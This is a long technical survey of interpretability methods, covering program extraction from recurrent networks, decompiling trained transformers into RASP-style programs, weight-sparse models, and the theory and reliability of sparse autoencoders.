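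Noise was one common cause of failure. When the task was to compute the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states nearly formed a lattice, but MIPS assigned the wrong integer to a few of them. A person could probably still guess the formula from the resulting table, but MIPS's search failed because it required an exact match. MIPS also had no way to represent continuous variables, which some networks used instead of a finite set of states, as in tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far.

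The six-symbol limit may explain why MIPS handled addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7. In base 3, the output digit is the remainder after dividing the sum of the carry and the two input digits by 3, which takes seven symbols to write in the notation MIPS searches. A longer search would help with these bases, but not with the continuous variables. Small networks can also be hard to explain, and researchers still cannot fully explain one recurrent network with only 432 parameters.

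### Whether the program describes the network

Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved if all the program's outputs are correct. As with the squaring machine, a faithful program must also move between states as the network does, which this measure does not check. MIPS fits its formulas to the network's observed transitions, so there is more reason to think a successful MIPS program is faithful than one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from examples.

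For bitwise AND, the correct output is 1 if both current input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The program from MIPS keeps two state bits, and when the current inputs differ, one of these bits also depends on the previous state. This dependence never affects the output, so a one-line program without memory would score the same on the benchmark. But if MIPS tabulated the transitions correctly, the longer program is more faithful to the network, because the network's hidden state keeps information about earlier inputs that the task doesn't require.

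For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues also translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with automated theorem proving, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still make mistakes on untested inputs. One could test the network on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, but that would not show whether it handles longer sequences correctly.

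Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted finite-state machines from RNNs that accept or reject strings. They used L\*, an algorithm that proposes a machine and revises it whenever it receives a counterexample, a string that the machine and the network classify differently. To find counterexamples, they built a rough second machine by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. When the two machines classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If the network's answer differed from the proposed machine's, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and needed splitting.

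The method recovered the right machine for all seven languages in a standard benchmark, taking less than two seconds for each. It also exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such mistake. MIPS requires perfect accuracy on only one test batch, so one of its programs could also be right on an input where the network is wrong.

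Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the process can stop when the two machines agree with each other but not with the network. They aimed to match which inputs the network accepts, not its internal organisation. L\* always proposes the smallest machine consistent with its evidence, so it would leave out redundant memory like that in the AND program.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued in the 1990s that clustering hidden states can produce finite-state descriptions of networks that have no finite states. He simulated a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting states, all within 0.01 of one point. By the seventh step, some gave different outputs from the others, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range. If all these starting states were put in one cluster, its transitions would seem random even though the network is deterministic, and smaller clusters would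 only delay the problem.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), however, Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly learns a language that a finite-state machine can recognise must organise its hidden states to match such a machine. The four tight clusters in the binary addition network suggest that its hidden states are organised this way. But the sequences in the MIPS benchmark have only 10 or 20 items, so they provide little evidence that the clusters stay separate over hundreds of steps. Kolen accepts that none of this matters to someone who wants only the finite-state machine and will throw the network away. That is a fair defence of using MIPS to write programs, but not of using it to explain networks.

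### Work since MIPS

Recent methods relax some of these restrictions. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters hidden states, takes the most common transition for each input, and splits states to resolve conflicts. A few noisy entries should affect this method less than MIPS's exact formula search, but keeping only the most common transition can also hide real irregularities in the network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles sets of input symbols that are infinite or too large to list in a full transition table.

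Verification still mostly applies to the extracted machine rather than the original network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from RNNs that choose actions with incomplete information about their surroundings. It fits a finite-state controller to their decisions on sampled runs, and verification software can then check the controller. The controller could still differ from the RNN in situations that never came up in the samples. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves properties of the controllers it extracts from recurrent networks, and states that the proofs carry over to the networks only under further conditions.

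*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to MIPS, addresses the continuous variables that MIPS could not handle. It uses a transformer designed so that each part either copies a number from one position to another or does simple arithmetic, usually on two numbers. During training, the selection of which numbers to use gradually becomes all-or-nothing, while the numbers themselves can remain continuous. Zhang and colleagues report that extraction works about as well as MIPS on the tasks the two methods share, and that it extends to tasks with continuous intermediate values. However, the method explains a network built for the purpose, not an ordinary transformer. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the architecture's constraints led to different programs for the same task, all of which produced equivalent outputs.

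## Decompiling transformers into short programs

MIPS treats a network as a machine that moves from one state to the next, which suits recurrent networks. Transformers have no such single state, because they process all positions of an input in parallel and use attention to pass information between them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrite a trained transformer as a program in a language made of transformer operations, then delete as much of the program as they can. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they work with ordinary small transformers of the GPT-2 type, trained in the standard way.

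### Transformer parts and the RASP language

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, letter or number) into a vector and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer adds its results to this sum, the residual stream. An attention head computes a query vector at position $i$ and a key vector at each position $s$ up to $i$. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight that key's position receives, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from these positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a layer of neurons to each position separately. Before attention and before the MLP, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At the end, an output matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

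Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, introduced the programming language RASP (restricted access sequence processing) in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Each RASP variable holds one value per position in the input. In an example from *Tracr* (2023), when the input is "hello", `tokens` holds the five letters, `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and `3*indices` holds 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Multiplying by 3 acts on each position separately, as an MLP does. To combine positions, a program selects which positions are relevant to each position and then aggregates their values, much as an attention head does.

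Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found that RASP programs help predict how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. But training may not produce the program a person would write. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that a trained network's attention only partly matched the RASP program for string reversal.

Another conjecture involving RASP is that a transformer will show length generalisation, meaning it will handle inputs longer than those in its training data, if a short RASP program can solve the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted language, RASP-L, partly because full RASP allows arithmetic on positions, and position vectors that support such arithmetic for 20 tokens may not support it for 50. If networks generalise because they contain these short programs, it should be possible to extract them. Compilers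 such as Tracr can turn a RASP program into transformer weights, but according to Huang and colleagues nobody had managed the reverse for an ordinary trained transformer.

### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP (decompiled RASP). Every program starts with two variables. `token` records which token is at each position, and `pos` records the position's number, both as lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With an alphabet of a, b and c, for instance, the token b is (0, 1, 0). Four operations produce everything else:

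| Operation | Result at position $i$ | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| select | a score $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^{T} A\, v_k(s)$ for each position $s \le i$ | comparison of queries and keys |
| aggregate | the average of $w(s)$ over positions $s \le i$, weighted by the scores | averaging by an attention head |
| element-wise operation | $f(v_1(i), v_2(i), \dots)$ | MLP |
| project | $A\,v(i)$, which is added to the logits | output matrix |

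The letters $v$ and $w$ stand for variables, $A$ for a matrix and $f$ for any function. Aggregate converts scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the same softmax formula as a real attention head:

$$a_{i,s} = \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}$$

An aggregate that uses several selectors adds their scores first. In the original RASP, a selection is yes or no rather than a score. D-RASP also lets $A$ and $f$ be whatever the network has learned, so a D-RASP program can be as hard to read as the network.

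Huang and colleagues prove that if a linear map can exactly replace every layer normalisation in a GPT-2-style transformer, then a D-RASP program exists that gives the same outputs. One can calculate this program directly from the weights. Its variables also determine the residual stream at every layer, so the program follows the network's internal computation as well as its answers. The assumption about layer normalisation is

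$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The right-hand side replaces the division with multiplication by a fixed factor $\gamma'$. For example, without a scale or shift, ordinary normalisation turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), whereas the linear version with $\gamma' = 1$ turns them into (−1, 1) and (−2, 2).

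The proof needs linearity because the residual stream is a sum. Applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results, so the program can handle each part separately. Dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum would make each part's contribution depend on the others. In practice, the linear version only has to be a good approximation, and Huang and colleagues train $\gamma'$ to make it one.

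The same reasoning makes attention weights readable. Let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and let $Q$ and $K$ be a head's query and key matrices. At the first layer, the residual stream is $E\,\text{token} + P\,\text{pos}$, so the product of a query and a key has four terms, with these matrices in the middle:

$$E^{T}Q^{T}K E, \qquad E^{T}Q^{T}K P, \qquad P^{T}Q^{T}K E, \qquad P^{T}Q^{T}K P$$

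Each product becomes the matrix $A$ of a select operation. The leftmost has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entry for the pair (a, b) is how strongly the head favours an earlier b when the current token is a. The rightmost does the same for pairs of positions. The network's hidden vectors, which may have 256 entries with no individual meaning, disappear from these products.

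The exact program soon becomes very long, however, because each head makes an averaged copy of every variable available to it. With four heads per layer, the two original variables become ten after the first attention step. Splitting the MLP into separate functions of single variables doubles this to 20. The number grows tenfold with each further layer, to 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a selector for every pairing of a query variable with a key variable, so the fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million selectors. A network with one layer of four heads translates into 56 lines, and one with four such layers into 16,201,616.

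### Pruning and simplifying the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection in the network. An open gate lets the value through, and a closed gate replaces it with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise, on average over inputs,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, M') + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e$$

The left-hand term measures how much the predictions of the pruned network $M'$ differ from those of the original $M$, and $\theta_e$ is the probability that gate $e$ stays open. A larger $\lambda$ usually gives a shorter but less accurate program. Writing out 16 million lines before deleting most of them would be impractical, so Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then split the surviving connections into individual paths, prune those, and finally prune the pairings of queries and keys.

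They then try to replace the learned matrices with simple ones from a library. For example, the identity matrix matches equal tokens (`k==q`), and a shifted identity matrix matches each position with the one before it (`k==q-1`). A similar library for MLPs includes a function that puts a 1 at a vector's largest entry and zeros elsewhere. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so a person still has to work out what most of the operations do. Huang and colleagues push the remaining matrices towards zeros and whole numbers, and interpret the remaining MLPs by comparing their inputs with their effects.

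The gates are trained to reproduce the network's predictions, but the final clean-up of the matrices minimises errors on the original task. The clean-up stops if the program's agreement with the network falls too far, but it could still make the program more correct than the network and therefore less faithful to it.

### Finding the most frequent character

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent character in a string. The networks with 56 and 16,201,616 lines both shrink to the same three-line program:

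```python
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean that no selector remains, so every position gets the same weight. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues use the string "o b r o", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the network averages over six tokens, so `a1` is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b, r, the start marker and the separator. The next line passes only the letters' values to the logits, so o gets the highest logit. This program agrees with the one-layer network on 99% of test inputs and with the four-layer network on almost all of them, even though the larger network has 16 heads.

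### Copying a string with an induction head

Another task is to repeat a string in which no token occurs twice. Apart from some special handling of the markers, the main steps of the extracted program are:

```python
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

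Suppose the string is C A B. The first selector matches each position with the one before it, so `a1` holds the preceding token, which is C at A's position and A at B's. After the separator, a rule for markers makes the network output C. The second selector then matches this C with the position where `a1` is C. That position contains A, so `a2` becomes A and the network outputs it. In the same way, A leads to B. After B, the matching position contains only the separator, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copying.

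This two-step mechanism is an induction head. One head records the preceding token at every position, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Researchers had already found induction heads in real language models. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", for example, an induction head can raise the score of "Curie" after the next "Marie". The mechanism is less reliable when a repeated token is followed by different tokens. In the string A B A C, both B and C follow A, and the program would average them.

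The program also covers more cases than a typical circuit. A circuit drawn for one input length would have to connect the prediction to every position where the matching token might be, and a longer string would need a different diagram. The program expresses all these connections with one aggregate operation.

Copying is harder when single tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot. For this task, Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training. The earlier version compares both the current and the preceding token with earlier positions and adds the scores, so a position that matches both scores highest. The final version uses an MLP to combine three successive tokens into one variable with an entry for every possible triple, and then compares triples. Both versions were over 99% accurate on the longest strings, so, as with the squaring machine, the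 change in method is almost undetectable from the outputs.

### How often decompilation succeeded

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They call a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. They then choose the shortest program that passes.

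On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised to longer inputs. No network did so on the other three, which were parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s), binary addition, and copying strings with many repetitions. In this main comparison, the networks that could be decompiled were exactly those that generalised.

The other tests used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. At each step, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. Networks generalised to longer strings on 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for 9 of the 14. It failed for all three languages where networks did not generalise. Some of the successes were easy, such as the language of strings of only 1s. Its program is a constant, because the next symbol can always be either another 1 or the end of the string.

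Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
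| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards without repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The table weakens the evidence for a link between length generalisation and successful decompilation. At least three networks could be decompiled although they did not generalise, and three that generalised could not be decompiled. The table also shows that different seeds can produce different programs for the same task. Changing the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ has a similar but smaller effect. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that passed the threshold gave the same program, and in most other cases one run's connections were a subset of another's.

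Successful decompilation is good evidence that the network contains the extracted mechanism, because the program comes from the network's weights. It is weaker evidence that nothing else in the network matters. The program can behave differently from the network on up to a tenth of inputs, and the final simplification takes two published programs below that threshold, to 86% and 80%. The pruning also favours the smallest sufficient set of parts, so if a network had two parallel circuits, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, the penalty would favour keeping only one.

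### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues argue that networks that fail on longer inputs probably don't contain a short program, so one should not expect to decompile them. They regard failures to decompile them as a finding about transformers rather than a shortcoming of the method. But the method could also miss a short program that is there.

Several results support their reading. Even with the original layer normalisation, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to match 90% of inputs. Some of the failed networks had not learned the task. The addition network, for example, was right on only 50% of inputs even at the lengths it was trained on, so it had no correct algorithm to extract.

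One language tested consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a RASP dialect based on counting, cannot express this language. Decompilation failed, even though the network scored 100% at every tested length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design especially hard test strings, so the failure may be better evidence of what the network learned than its test score.

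Other failures look more like limits of the method. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones. When they required the programs to match the networks only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the networks but not the other three. The three that could be decompiled evidently handled short inputs in a fairly simple way, which the original test missed because it also required the programs to reproduce the networks' mistakes on longer inputs.

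The clearest problem is that decompilation failed for strings of brackets nested at most 3 deep, although it worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and the depth 3 network also scored 100% at every length. The program for depth 4 counts opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none is. Replacing four with three would give an equally short program for depth 3.

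The network may have used a different method, but program length cannot have been the obstacle. The network had only one layer and one head, and the paper's worked example translates a network of this size into 13 lines even before pruning. Decompilation failed because no linear map could adequately replace the layer normalisation. A version of the programming language with an extra operation for rescaling vectors might describe the same network in a few more lines.

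Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a program when layer normalisation is not close to linear or when an MLP cannot be split. They consider this uncommon, but it accounts for all five failures among the 14 languages with length generalisation. A failed decompilation therefore means that the method found no short D-RASP program with linear normalisation that matched the network over the chosen lengths. It is only weak evidence that the network has no short algorithm.

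The results also provide little evidence about large language models. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that such a model might contain short subprograms for particular tasks, as induction heads already indicate, but leave this for future work.

### Training networks to be readable

Another option is to make the network easier to read from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict a transformer during training so that a fixed procedure can convert it into a discrete program, without a search for a hidden algorithm. Attention selects particular positions instead of blending many, and each head's output stays separate instead of being added to the others. Programmers can then use ordinary code-analysis tools to find errors in the program.

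The restrictions make training harder. Friedman, Wettig and Chen report that the networks can perform poorly on longer inputs and often fail to find concise solutions. For many tasks, a person could write a program in the same format that achieves perfect accuracy, but training does not find it. They also question whether larger programs would be easy to understand, since a discrete program can still be too long or intricate to follow.

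OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) imposes a looser restriction, forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero. Each part then has few connections, so circuits are easier to isolate. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing a circuit's parts while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance, which is evidence that those parts are necessary.

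*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can also be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. But the paper says weight-sparse models keep only "some language modeling capability", so making a model more readable this way reduces its performance. This approach also requires training a new model, and the explanation applies to that model.

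OpenAI's researchers try to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. They train the sparse model together with the bridges so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. This could let researchers study the more readable sparse model in place of the dense one. But good predictions from the mixture would show only that the bridges carry useful information between the models, and the dense model might still process that information differently.

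## Sparse dictionaries: recovering a language model's representations from activations

Huang and colleagues could start every program from two known variables, the token and its position. The middle layers of a large language model hold many more variables, and nobody has a list of them. Because of superposition, reading neurons one at a time would not produce one. Sparse autoencoders are used to try to recover this list from recorded activations.

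### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions. Its encoder computes a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W(x-b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

Training determines $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$. Each column of $D$ is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in activation space, and $c$ sets how closely an activation must match an entry before the entry becomes active. In the standard version, $\sigma$ is ReLU. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has numbers. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a dictionary of 4,096 entries for activations of 768 numbers, with 40 entries active at a time.

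The usual loss has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. The columns of $D$ must have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the coefficients. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature of strength 1 has its own column, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the feature's coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1.

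The TopK version avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The researcher has to choose $k$, and the same limit applies whether an activation has few features or many.

After training, a person or a language model names each entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The entries can be the model's own features only if the activations have the form $x = Af$, where the columns of $A$ are fixed directions and $f$ lists the strengths of the features, only a few of which are above zero. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Even if it holds, the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be $A$.

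### When the sparser dictionary is wrong

Suppose a model has a feature for legal text along the direction (1, 0) and one for formal tone along (0, 1). Among 100 activations, 80 contain both features at strength 1, 10 contain only the legal feature and 10 contain only the formal one. The true dictionary has one entry for each feature. Another dictionary adds a third entry for "formal legal text" along (0.71, 0.71), the sum of the two directions scaled to length 1.

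| Features present | Activations | Total coefficient per activation, true dictionary | Total coefficient per activation, rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Legal only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all 100 | | 180 | 133 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. The rival has a lower L1 penalty and fewer active entries in total, 100 against the true dictionary's 180. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the rival's coefficients. For instance, the coefficient of the legal entry is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is zero when both features are present. The loss therefore favours a dictionary with an entry for something the model represents only as a combination.

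With TopK, the outcome depends on $k$. If $k = 1$, the true dictionary misses one of the two features in 80 activations, while the rival makes no errors. If $k = 2$, both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. If the dictionary is also limited to two entries, the true one has the lower loss, because a dictionary with just the combined and legal entries cannot reconstruct an activation that contains only the formal feature.

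### Feature splitting and absorption

The same arithmetic is even simpler when one feature implies another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the example of one entry for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". If 30 out of 100 words starting with L are "lion", and the model represents the letter and the animal along separate directions, the true dictionary needs 70 + 2 × 30 = 130 activations across the 100 words. Pointing the "lion" entry along the sum of both directions reduces this to 100 without enlarging the dictionary, but the "starts with L" entry then no longer activates on "lion".

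In feature absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general feature, so the general entry fails to activate where it should. A researcher who used the general entry as a detector would miss those cases, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem. In a related change called feature splitting, several specific entries in a larger dictionary replace one general entry from a smaller one.

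Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain splitting with a model that has features for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one entry for these features, the best choice is mostly the pet direction. With two entries, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry is active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can have separate entries for pet, dog and cat. The general feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further.

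They found an example in autoencoders trained on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which the best entry for the initial letter "a" was active:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

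At size 2,048, separate entries covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs. However, the largest autoencoder could use 128 active entries and the smaller two only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared, so the limit on active entries may matter more than dictionary size.

### What the recovery theorems require

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover a model's features. They assume that features are independent and that each is zero with probability $S$. Their simplified autoencoder has no thresholds or penalty and reuses the encoder's weights in the decoder. In one example, a model stores three features in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2),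 because the last two features partly cancel. The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

Better training could not fix this example, because the activation contains only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8. Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder does recover the features as $S$ approaches 1, when an activation almost never contains two features at once. This condition is very strong for a model with many features. With 10,000 features, each independently active on one input in a thousand, $S$ would be 0.999, but an average activation would still contain ten features.

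Peng and colleagues allow up to $K$ features at once but assume that the activation never hides information about them. Formally, there must be a positive number $\gamma$ such that

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$$

for every list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero values. Two lists of $K$ active features can differ in at most $2K$ places, so the condition ensures that different lists give different activations. The example from Cui and colleagues violates it, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) add up to zero.

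They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size that meets the same condition can reproduce every activation exactly using at most $K$ entries for each. No dictionary of any size can do so with a limit below $K$, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ entries for some activations. The condition also excludes the rival dictionary from the legal example, because its combined entry is a weighted sum of the other two. However, ordinary training does not impose the condition.

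Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the number of features, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ to a chosen accuracy if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $M$ is the total number of features and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A feature must therefore be common compared with all the features that do not fit into the dictionary taken together. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is certain to recover only about 10 times as many, although simulations recovered far more than the theorem promises.

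The recovery principle requires that $k$ equals the true $K$, that the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. A version for hierarchies drops this last requirement for parent and child features, such as pet and dog. It guarantees entries that are active on the right inputs, but their directions may be wrong, because subtracting some of the pet direction from the dog entry can be offset by increasing the pet coefficient.

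In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) study whether training will find a good dictionary. Their training method, bias adaptation, adjusts each entry's threshold during training so that the entry is active on a suitable share of inputs. They prove that the method recovers every feature when the activations are sparse sums of features with nonnegative strengths and meet several further conditions. The proof covers a simplified setting and doesn't show that a real language model's activations meet these conditions.

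Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without reference to the true features. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from order and sign. The coefficients have to match as well, because two encoders can share a dictionary and disagree about which entries are active. For example, suppose the dictionary entries are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two can be active at once. The activation (1, 1) can then be written as the sum of the first two entries, each with coefficient 1, or of the last two, each with coefficient about 0.75.

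Their remedy is a condition that one can measure on a trained autoencoder. For any two inputs, take all the entries active on either of them. Every list of coefficients $v$ that uses only those entries must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|Dv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

for a small $\delta$, which means that the entries are nearly at right angles to one another. If two autoencoders meet this condition, if no two entries always occur together, and if the coefficients vary enough, then the differences between the autoencoders shrink to zero as their reconstruction errors do. Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and found that their original assumption about variation was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one. They also state that the theorem does not show that either autoencoder has found the true features.

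### Whether real activations meet the conditions

Most of these conditions refer to the true features, so nobody can check them directly. Some clearly fail in language. For example, "lion" always starts with L, so the features for "lion" and "starts with L" violate both independence and the requirement that each sometimes occurs without the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Some researchers also argue that models represent certain properties along curves or in several dimensions. If so, a list of single directions would be the wrong kind of description. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated features could produce such shapes.

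They tested their theory indirectly. If true features exist and larger dictionaries recover more of them, then entries in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different texts should share entries. They trained autoencoders of nine sizes on 90 million texts, using two embedding models. They counted two entries as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7). Around 70% of the entries in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% matched across different training texts. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1%.

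These results count against the view that larger dictionaries only divide the same space more finely. They fit the theory but don't rule out another explanation, that autoencoders could agree on combined entries because the same features occur together in all the training texts. Peng and colleagues also tested embeddings of whole texts, and left the internal activations of ordinary language models for future work.

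### Two random seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose ran a more direct test. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 entries, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because the entries have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair them one-to-one across the two dictionaries, maximizing the average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

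Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared with a dictionary of 131,072 entries. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would still have no match after a few more seeds.

Some dictionary entries found under only one random seed were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the entry was active. The closest match under the other seed was an unrelated entry for characters inside longer words. Entries found under both seeds were easier to explain on average, but a single training run evidently misses some features that a person would consider meaningful.

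The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoders' design and training. Larger dictionaries and higher values of $k$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2. Google DeepMind also told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so similarity among them is not independent evidence.

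Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Peng and colleagues instead interpret each dictionary as containing some true features and some mixtures that depend on the training run. The two interpretations differ on whether better training would make the dictionaries converge.

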